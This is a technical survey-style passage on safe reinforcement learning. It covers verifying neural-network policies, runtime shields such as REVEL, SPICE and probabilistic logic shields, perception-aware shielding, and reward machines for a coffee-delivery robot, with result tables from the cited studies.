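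Corsi and colleagues first use random samples to divide the inputs into regions that appear safe or unsafe. A verification program then checks the apparently safe regions and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. This can leave about 60,000 unsafe regions, which would be slow to search at every step. The researchers therefore merge neighbouring regions, even if the merged regions include some safe inputs. The shield then runs more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

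| Task | Slowdown, shield always on | Steps with guided shield on | Slowdown, guided shield | Computing time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times | 21–71% |

Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each Particle World agent. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the savings there come with only a statistical guarantee. The slowdowns are large partly because each shield in the test had to enforce 1,000 LTL formulas, but the percentage saved does not depend on the number of formulas.

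The savings will be smaller for policies that are often unsafe. In Mapless Navigation, the shield was on for less than 4 per cent of the steps with three of the agents but for more than half with the other two. Dividing the inputs into regions may also not be worthwhile for a monitor like the train's, which already takes little computation.

### What a counterexample is worth to an engineer

A counterexample shows where to look for a fault, which may be outside the network. The highway check exposed problems in the simulator, and the analysis by Katz and colleagues revealed an error in the program that generated the aircraft networks. A complete list of counterexample regions also shows where the engineer needs a fallback or more training data. However, more training does not guarantee that a network will pass, as the second highway network shows. Engineers can also verify the policy repeatedly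 during training, as the REVEL method does.

A counterexample does not show how likely an accident is. The second highway network had thousands of counterexample regions but no crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs. The number of regions is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends partly on how the network divides up its inputs. An action outside the envelope may also be harmless if the envelope is stricter than necessary. Simulating each counterexample, as Prebet and colleagues did, helps separate real crashes from these harmless actions.

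The solver may also report states that never occur in practice, because it checks every state that satisfies the invariant, including some that the network's earlier decisions might always avoid. The reversed climb advisory is dangerous if an aircraft gets into that situation, but the check doesn't establish that the networks would ever bring it there. Reachability analysis takes earlier decisions into account, but its cells make it less exact.

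### Larger networks, imperfect sensors and other pilots

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Some programs can verify networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only small areas around individual inputs. The method by Katz and colleagues is limited mainly by the number of inputs, so it can't handle networks that work from camera images. Teuber and colleagues write that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of safe networks.

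Sensor errors make a proof even harder. Julian and Kochenderfer also built HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right, and proved it safe with exact position data. When they allowed position errors of 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder, finding the possible advisories took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the advice might keep switching until the aircraft nearly collided.

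The assumption that the intruder flies level is also unrealistic, because its pilot may try to avoid a collision too. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model an encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved in KeYmaera X that, under certain conditions, the pilot of the first aircraft can always avoid a near collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. These limits must keep the intruder less manoeuvrable than the first aircraft, since otherwise it could force a collision. An envelope based on the proved conditions might let engineers check networks for encounters with manoeuvring intruders.

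## Keeping a symbolic policy verified during training in REVEL

Checking a finished network, as in the aircraft and highway cases, doesn't prevent accidents while the network is learning. A shield does, but most shields stay just as strict throughout training, whatever the agent learns. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which computes a new shield several times during training, based on what the network has learned so far.

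REVEL verifies a simple program that imitates the network, because verifying the network itself after each round of training was too slow in 2020. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verification programs of the time failed to verify any network from their test tasks within half an hour. REVEL's shields change as the policy changes, unlike the adaptive train shields, which loosen as measurements of the environment come in.

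### A network, a program and a set of safe states

A REVEL policy has three parts: a neural network f, a program g and a set of states φ. The program g divides the possible states into regions with straight boundaries and applies one linear rule in each. For a car that follows another, g might set the acceleration to one weighted sum of the gap and the closing speed when the gap is wide, and to a different weighted sum when the gap is narrow.

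The set φ is an invariant, like the one for the train: a set of safe states that the program g never leaves. The proof of this relies on a worst-case model, written P#, which gives a set of states that includes everything that could follow a given action. In state s, the combined policy h acts as follows:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

The agent takes the network's action only if every state that could follow lies in φ. Otherwise it takes the program's action, which also keeps it in φ. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works, so the combination is safe even if the network is untrained.

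### One round of training

An engineer writes the first program and supplies its invariant. Each round of training then has three steps.

REVEL first trains a network to imitate the program, a step Anderson and colleagues call lifting. An imperfect imitation can't be unsafe, because the network's actions still have to pass the check against φ. A reviewer of the paper worried that it could be, but later dropped the objection.

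In the second step, an ordinary learning algorithm improves the network with gradient updates. The program and φ stay the same, so the agent can explore freely within φ.

The third step, projection, produces a new program that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible while remaining provably safe. The algorithm picks a region of the old program, splits it in two and fits a new linear rule in each half. It keeps the change if the new program behaves more like the improved policy than the old one did.

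Fitting these rules safely is the difficult part. A linear rule is a short list of numbers, so the algorithm can draw a box around the current numbers and shrink it until the verifier proves that every rule in the box is safe. It then adjusts the rule to match the network more closely. If the adjusted rule falls outside the box, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point inside before drawing a new box. So the verifier has to check only a small region of possible rules.

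The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of reachable states with a simple shape that encloses it, such as a range for each variable. If the shape contains no unsafe states, the system can't reach one. The shape may also include states the system can't reach, so some safe rules fail the check.

### Mirror descent and the regret bound

A standard way to optimize under a constraint is to take a gradient step and then return to the nearest permitted point. Mirror descent generalizes this by allowing other measures of distance. In REVEL, each point is a whole policy, and the permitted points are programs with a safety proof. The idea comes from PROPEL, an earlier method for learning policies written as programs, which did not deal with safety.

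Anderson and colleagues proved a bound on the regret, which is how much more the programs cost on average than the best possible program g*. If J is the expected discounted cost and REVEL produces programs g₁ to g_T in T rounds, then

E[(1/T) Σ J(gₜ)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

- σ measures the random noise in the estimated gradients.
- ε is the largest error in a projection.
- β is the systematic error from estimating gradients from samples.
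- L limits how abruptly the gradient of the cost can change between policies.
- ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the program overrides the network.

More rounds shrink only the 1/T term. The ζ term arises because the network learns nothing from steps in which the program acts. Frequent interventions by the shield therefore slow learning, which is the theoretical argument for updating the shield.

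The bound is of little use for predicting how well REVEL will do in practice. It compares REVEL with the best program, which may be much worse than the best network. The proof also assumes that the cost function is convex, so that gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Control problems rarely satisfy this assumption, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

### Following a car more closely

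One test task is a version of Fulton and Platzer's adaptive cruise control. In this version, the car can choose any acceleration within a range and should follow the car ahead as closely as possible, while that car accelerates or brakes at random.

A simplified calculation shows why a new shield helps. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed and the gap is closing at 4 m/s. If the first program brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 8 metres to stop the gap from closing, so φ can't include a 6-metre gap at this closing speed. A static shield would never let the network enter that state, even if the network had learned to brake harder. If REVEL finds a program that brakes at 2 m/s² and proves it safe, the car needs only 4 metres, and φ can grow.

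The trained policies differed in the same way. All of them began by speeding up to close the gap. The policy with a static shield was the first to slow down, while the REVEL policy closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. Two policies without a shield braked too late or too weakly and hit the car ahead.

### Results on ten tasks

The two unshielded methods were deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. DDPG received a penalty for violations. The table shows violations per training run, averaged over five runs, and the time REVEL spent on training the network and on updating the shield.

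| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network | REVEL: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road with a speed limit | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Same, in two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Road with noise | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Same, in two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
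| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum with a speed limit | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

The evidence for REVEL's safety is its proof, which in these experiments covers only a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. REVEL's costs were about the same as or lower than DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks. It did better than a static shield on four tasks, two of them (the noisy road and the valley) by a wide margin.

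Updating the shield was slow. Each run included only five updates, but they took 87 per cent of the run's time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, which have simple safety rules. In the task with an obstacle beside the route, one update took about an hour and a half.

The slow updates were also the main concern of the reviewers, whose comments the conference NeurIPS (2020) published. One asked how REVEL's computing time compared with a static shield's. Others pointed out that an engineer has to supply the worst-case model, and that a piecewise linear program may need a great many regions when the state has many variables. In the version they read, the static shield did better than REVEL in the valley, the reverse of the published result, so this comparison may depend on details of the training. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews recommended borderline acceptance and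 praised the growing set of safe states.

### Learning the model as well as the policy

Engineers wrote REVEL's worst-case models by hand for each task. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which instead learns a model from the agent's experience. At each time step, SPICE approximates the model with linear equations and works backwards from the safety rule to a condition on the next few actions.

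In their example, a car moving at 0.9 must not exceed a speed of 1. Each action a changes the speed by 0.1a, plus or minus an error of up to 0.01. To be safe for two steps, the car must satisfy a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the car can't brake, the shield reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.8.

On the same ten tasks, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO on average. But it still had 286 violations in adaptive cruise control, compared with 684 for CPO. The first policy runs without protection because there is no model yet. The linear equations are also accurate only near the current state, so SPICE can't predict far ahead.

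*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) extended the analysis to the whole task with a method called VELM. VELM learns the environment's dynamics as formulas, which may include sines and cosines, and adds a margin for the largest error seen in the data. It then imitates the network with a linear controller whose coefficients change at every time step and verifies this controller on the learned model. During exploration, it keeps the network within the states the controller can reach.

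VELM took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and nearly all of those came from the unprotected first policy. Building shields took about 28 per cent of the running time. The safety guarantee depends on how accurate the learned formulas are. If the real next state falls outside the predicted range once in 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees only about an 82 per cent probability of staying safe over 200 steps.

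### Planning a way around an obstacle

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to improve the backup policy. In model predictive shielding (MPS), the shield simulates taking the agent's proposed action and then following a backup policy, such as braking. If this brings the agent safely to rest within a set number of steps, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, and a robot may stop repeatedly in front of the same obstacle.

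*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner instead. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a short series of actions that earns the most reward and passes only through states from which the backup policy could still stop safely. It uses the network's estimates to judge what happens after the plan ends. The agent carries out the first action and also learns from it. The backup policy acts only if the planner finds nothing.

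In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for MPS. In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. With one type of robot, MPS mostly pushed the agent back from the first opening, and the return was −0.9, compared with 13.0 with the dynamic shield.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran REVEL on five tasks without moving obstacles. It earned less reward than the dynamic shield on all five and less than MPS on four, although its results varied widely between runs. They didn't test it with moving obstacles because a worst-case model would have been hard to write.

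They proved that, if the planner has unlimited time to search, the reward lost through its interventions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the length of the plan. Their plans had five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the theorem guarantees little for plans this short. The method also requires an exact, deterministic model, and planning took 0.4 seconds per step, too slow for a car in traffic.

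### Verifying the learned policy itself

Verification programs have improved since 2020. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, check the network itself during training, which REVEL was designed to avoid. They first try to prove safety over a few steps, then gradually increase the number of steps, reusing results from earlier checks. If they can't prove one network safe from every starting state, they train additional networks for the remaining states.

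They proved safety for 80 steps in a lane-following task, 50 steps for a car avoiding moving obstacles and 15 steps for a drone with 12 state variables. For networks trained by six other methods, the proofs never covered more than 14 steps. In lane following, safety greatly reduced the average reward, to 214 compared with 383 for the best of the other methods. The guarantee applies only to the finished networks, so the agent could still crash during training.

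*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree as the policy, so it needs no separate program or shield. When the verifier finds a violation, the method traces it back to earlier states and trains the tree further from those states. In the valley task, where the car had to reach the top within 200 steps, this produced a verified policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starting states.

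They also tested trees that balance a pole on a cart. One had a nearly perfect average return but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Further training raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, short of the target of 200. Most runs stopped there because the verifier ran out of memory, even though the system has only four state variables.

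VESPA and the method by Wu and colleagues both need a known model of the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists long time horizons, policies with memory, groups of agents and modern network designs as open problems.

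## Putting rules inside the network of an agent that sees images

Most of the shields and monitors described so far take exact positions, speeds or water levels as input, and the Seaquest shield read its facts from the simulator's internal state. A car on a real road has to rely on its camera, so it can't apply the rule "don't accelerate towards an obstacle" until it has worked out from the image where the obstacles are.

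In tasks based on images, a neural network usually provides this grounding, and the network can be wrong. The shield then applies correct rules to a misread scene. If the network misses a pedestrian, for example, even a formally verified shield can let the car drive on.

### Weighting actions by how likely they are to be safe

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, include the perception network's uncertainty in the safety rules' calculation. They write the shield in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. The program contains the policy's probability for each action, the perception network's probabilities for facts such as "there is an obstacle in front", and the designer's safety rules. From these it calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s.

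The shield then changes the policy π to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

The denominator is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions, which is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. Ascari and colleagues later applied the same formula to whole manoeuvres.

Suppose a car's perception network gives a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle ahead and 0.2 for one on the left. Under the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90 per cent of the time, steering towards an obstacle always causes one, and braking is safe. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

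| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Steer left | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.60, so the original policy would act safely 60 per cent of the time. The shielded policy does so 78 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues proved that the shield never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the program's own probabilities. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the original policy, divided by their mean. The shield therefore helps only if some actions are safer than others, and if every action were 30 per cent safe, it would leave the policy unchanged.

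An ordinary filter needs a yes or no for each fact, so it would round 0.8 up to "obstacle ahead" and 0.2 down to "nothing on the left". It would block acceleration completely, and the car would act safely 92 per cent of the time, more often than with weighting. But if the probability of an obstacle ahead were 0.4, the filter would round it down to zero and leave the policy unchanged. The car would then act safely 78 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent with weighting.

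This kind of shield guarantees only an improvement in expectation, and the remaining risks add up over many steps. But the designer needs only rules about what makes an action dangerous, not a full model of the environment.

### How gradients pass through the rules

In the example, the probability that the original policy acts safely is

0.5 · (1 − 0.9f) + 0.2 · (1 − l) + 0.3,

where f and l are the probabilities of an obstacle ahead and on the left. ProbLog compiles any such program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. A learning algorithm can differentiate the circuit just as it differentiates the layers of a neural network. Here, raising f by 0.01 lowers the policy's safety by 0.0045.

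The algorithm can therefore train the shielded policy directly, adjusting the network so that π⁺, not π, earns more reward. When a filter instead keeps drawing actions from the policy until one passes, standard algorithms update π as if it had chosen the actions without the filter. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can keep the agent from finding the best policy even if the filter makes no mistakes. They proved that their method converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect, but the proof relies on the standard theorem about policy gradients, which for neural networks guarantees a local optimum at best.

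Reweighting alone could still reinforce dangerous actions that earn a high reward, since the shield only makes them less likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), multiplied by a weight α. The loss is zero for a policy that is certain to be safe and about 0.25 for the shielded policy in the example. Because the program calculates the safety of every action, the agent also learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

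The gradients could also flow into the perception network, but Yang and colleagues trained that network beforehand and froze it in their experiments. Otherwise, training could have reduced the safety loss by making the network detect fewer obstacles.

### Tests on two games and a racing track

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars in a grid and has to avoid fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a simulated car has to complete a lap without driving onto the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

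The perception networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on 100 test images. The filter used for comparison had the same rules and sensors but rounded the probabilities. The table shows violations during training on a scale that differs between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | No shield | Filter, perfect sensors | Weighting, perfect sensors | Filter, noisy sensors | Weighting, noisy sensors |
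|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 (random errors in movement) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 (one ghost) | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 (two ghosts) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 (smoother track) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 (more curves) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

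With noisy sensors, weighting led to fewer violations than the filter in five of the six tasks and earned at least as much reward in all six. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the sensor values harms safety. Their results support this only weakly, because the filter did about as badly with perfect sensors in most tasks.

Incomplete rules seem to have mattered more. In Car Racing, the sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, so the rules ignore its momentum. Even when the sensors made no errors, the strict filter led to more violations than having no shield. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent with incomplete sensors must be able to act a little unsafely to learn, which weighting allows but a strict filter doesn't.

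Both the safety loss and the reweighting were useful. In Stars 1 with noisy sensors, the violation score was 0.01 with both, 0.29 without the safety loss, and 0.47 without the reweighting. Too much emphasis on safety was harmful. In Pacman 1, raising α from 0.5 to 5 reduced the return from 0.71 to 0.31 and raised the violation score from 0.65 to 0.77.

Looking further ahead made the agent safer but slowed computation. In Pacman, extending the rules from one step to three lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the time to evaluate the circuit from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, evaluation took 27 seconds.

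### Adding a margin for the detector's error

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* presents VSRL, which uses a strict monitor and handles uncertainty about the image by assuming that its object detector is accurate. The detector finds the positions of dangerous objects in the image, and the monitor, derived from a dL proof, uses these positions to check each action. If an action fails the check, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen safe action.

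The detector needs little labelled data. The researchers created its training images from one picture of each object and one background, pasting the objects in random places. The detector only has to recognise objects that matter for safety. The policy network still receives the whole image, so it can learn by itself which other objects earn a reward.

The proof assumes that the detector finds every dangerous object and places it within a distance ε of its true position. The monitor can then add ε to its safety margin. The train described earlier needed 241 metres of clear track to accelerate from 20 m/s. If a camera could misplace the stopping point by up to 5 metres, the train would need 246 metres.

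Under the safety theorem, the agent never enters an unsafe state if the detector's error stays within ε, the model of the motion is correct, the agent starts in a safe state and some safe action is always available. This guarantee is stronger than one about average behavior because it covers every step of training. However, a margin for detector error can't make up for an object the detector misses altogether.

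The researchers compared VSRL with PPO on four simulated tasks. The table gives the median over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
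| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, which the agent can then clean up for more reward. VSRL prevented the agent from exploiting this. However, the images were simple, with objects of constant size on a plain background, so the detector could easily meet the assumption, which would be much harder with street scenes.

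### Estimating how often perception is wrong

An engineer using a real camera needs evidence about its errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a network return a set of possible answers instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true answer, for example 95 per cent of the time. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every answer in the set.

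The test used a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, the network had to identify which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in. Failures were generally less likely with the conformal shield, which used a set of possible combinations, than with a shield that treated the network's single best guess as correct. But when the set had to contain the true combination at least 99 per cent of the time, the sets grew so large that the shield often could not permit any action.

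The 95 per cent figure holds only if the images the robot receives resemble those used to calibrate the method. A shield can break this condition, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues leave a full safety guarantee to future work.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each true state. How often the network mistakes a blocked path for a clear one doesn't depend on how often the robot meets blocked paths. They calculate an interval for each error rate from labelled images, then track every belief about the true state that is consistent with the intervals.

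For example, suppose a robot's probability for a clear path is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network then outputs "clear". It does so for 70 to 90 per cent of clear paths and 20 to 40 per cent of blocked ones. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and at most 0.87. The shield uses the lower number. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.6 that an action is safe, the robot can't drive on yet.

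The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and again holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. The designer can choose how likely this is for data like the training images, but fog or a dirty lens could change the rates. The method also requires an exact model of how the robot moves, and the version with a proof is too slow for the largest of the four test systems.

### Learning the symbols along with the policy

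All these methods need labelled images of the relevant objects or states. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) instead trains the perception network during reinforcement learning, using only information about whether a move broke a rule.

One task is Sudoku with images of handwritten digits. The designer supplies the possible facts, such as "this cell contains a 3", and constraints on them, such as "a cell can't contain two numbers". The designer also gives each action a precondition. For example, the agent may write a 3 in a cell only if there is no 3 in the same row or column. Nobody tells the agent which digits the images show. But if writing a 3 breaks the rule, there must already be a 3 in that row or column, and the network can learn from this.

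The network's output goes into a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a circuit that gives zero probability to any description that violates the constraints. At each step, the program takes the most likely description of the board and blocks every action whose precondition is false in it. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions so they add up to 1. The policy trains as usual with these actions blocked, and the program updates the perception network every 1,000 steps.

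Han and colleagues ran 16 tasks from four kinds of puzzle, with five runs each. For five of these tasks, the table shows the share of training episodes that contained a violation.

| Task | PPO with an adjustable penalty | Probabilistic logic shield | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph (fourth graph) | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
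| Sudoku with images, 2 × 2 | 25.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Sudoku with images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

The learned mask had the lowest violation rate in all 16 tasks. An experiment with a single illegal move helps explain why. After training on that move, the agent with an adjustable penalty became less likely to repeat it but did not change its other choices. The agent with the learned mask lowered the probabilities of four related moves, because the same fact about the board made them all illegal. When Han and colleagues replaced the PSDD with an ordinary network, the results became very unstable.

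The method does not guarantee that the symbols are correct. The agent also has to break rules in order to learn them, so most violations occur early in training. These violations are harmless in Sudoku but would be unacceptable for a car among pedestrians. The mask also discards uncertainty. If one description of the board has a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent, the program treats the first as certain.

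### Filtering actions or teaching the network the rule

Even with reliable symbols, an engineer still has to decide where to enforce the rule. In the maze experiments by Oswald and colleagues, filtering during training worked better than having part of the network learn the rule.

In the learned version, an extra part of the network takes the relevant facts as input and learns to reproduce the filter's decisions. On the robot arm, for example, this part learns that the gripper may close only if its fingers are open, it isn't holding anything and it has reached the block.

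Oswald and colleagues also tested the designs on a simulated taxi in a network of streets with 741 junctions from Astoria, New York. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The results are for 5,000 trips between places that had not been destinations in training.

| Where the rules entered | Training steps | Trips completed | Extra distance compared with the shortest route |
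|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after training only | 1 million | 70.8% (± 2.2) | 3% |
| Filter during training and use | 1 million | 68.4% (± 4.4) | 4% |
| Learned by part of the network | 6 million | 64.0% (± 2.1) | 11% |

The two filters performed about equally well here, unlike in the maze. The learned rule did worse despite six times as much training. On the robot arm, however, it had sped up learning as much as the filter had.

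These results favour an external filter when the rules are known and correct. A filter also leaves a record of which facts permitted each action, which makes mistakes easier to trace. But its guarantee holds only if those facts are right. In the robot-arm task, the facts came from exact positions in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter would keep its advantage if they came from camera images.

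## Turning rules into rewards for a coffee-delivery robot

A designer can translate a rule into rewards instead of blocking forbidden actions. This method needs no model of the environment, unlike the shield for the water tank, and it works for goals as well as prohibitions. However, the agent can still break the rule.

A common example comes from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). A robot has to deliver a coffee to an office without breaking anything. It moves through a grid one cell at a time, picks up coffee by entering a cell with a coffee machine, and delivers it by entering the office. Some cells contain decorations, which break if the robot steps on them.

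### An automaton that pays rewards

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events, such as "the robot is at the office", and outputs a reward with each transition. The one for coffee delivery has two working states and an end state. The table follows the version in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020).

| Machine is in | Event | Machine moves to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
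| No coffee | robot reaches a coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The robot earns 1 for entering the office if it has already been to a coffee machine and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends on the past as well as the robot's position. The best move also depends on both. In a corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the robot should head for the coffee machine if it has no coffee and for the office if it does, but a policy based only on position would choose the same way in both cases. The agent therefore has to observe the reward machine's state too, as with the water tank's shield, and any standard learning algorithm then applies.

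Reward machines can express loops, conditions and tasks whose steps can be done in any order, such as collecting coffee and mail in either order before going to the office. They can't express rewards that require unlimited counting, because they have finitely many states.

If the robot breaks a decoration, it loses its chance of the final reward, but the machine gives no penalty. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the grid experiments. Suppose the robot can slip and, on a short route past a decoration, breaks it one time in ten. This risk multiplies the expected return by 0.9, as one extra step does, so the optimal policy takes the risky route if the safe one is at least two steps longer. The designer could add a penalty, but would then have to choose its size, as with the can-collecting robot.

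### Using each experience several times

If the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing. With ordinary Q-learning, it learns only that visiting the office is a poor way to get coffee. But the program has the whole reward machine, so it can calculate that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in the other state, where the robot has coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), stores one experience for each state of the reward machine after every action. By the time the robot first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office. The extra experiences are valid because the robot's movements don't depend on the reward machine's state. CRM needs a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. With a table of values, CRM still converges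 to an optimal policy.

The 2018 paper tested an earlier version of the method on four tasks in the office grid. That version learned to solve all four optimally within 50,000 training steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which also observed the machine's state, had not found an optimal policy by then.

The difference was larger for a simulated running robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training, the DDPG algorithm with CRM completed an average of nine laps per episode. DDPG alone did no better than random movement even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

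Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried training a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine. These policies often learned faster at first but settled on worse solutions. In the office, such a policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another would make the whole trip shorter. The running robot completed only about six laps because it reached each end at full speed and overshot. Separate policies did best in a different task, running to a distant point past several markers. CRM was unreliable there because the reward was so rare that reusing experience seldom helped the robot find it.

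The savings in experience can require much more computing, since the program performs an update for every machine state.

| Experiment | Average running time without CRM | Average running time with CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s |
| Grid modelled on Minecraft, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min |
| Touching moving balls in a set order, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h |
| Running back and forth, one task | 7.7 h | 6.4 h |

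This is a good exchange for a real robot, whose practice time is expensive, but less so in a fast simulator.

### From a formula to a reward

Someone still has to design the reward machine. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening generate the rewards from an LTL formula in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019). They introduced the method in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

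Suppose the robot must keep serving coffee forever:

G F coffee ∧ G F office ∧ G ¬decoration.

A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton with two sets of marked states, one for reaching the coffee machine and one for reaching the office. The automaton accepts a run if it visits both sets infinitely often. The robot earns a fixed reward whenever the automaton enters a set it still has to visit, and zero otherwise. After a reward at the coffee machine, further visits there earn nothing until the robot has been to the office. If the robot breaks a decoration, the automaton enters a state it can never leave, and the rewards stop. A run therefore satisfies the formula if and only if the rewards never end.

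Some formulas require the agent to guess. "F G home" means that the robot eventually goes home and stays there, but nothing in a finite run shows which arrival is the last. The agent can guess that the robot will stay home from then on by taking an extra action, which triggers a jump in the formula's automaton. If the robot leaves after that, the automaton doesn't accept the run.

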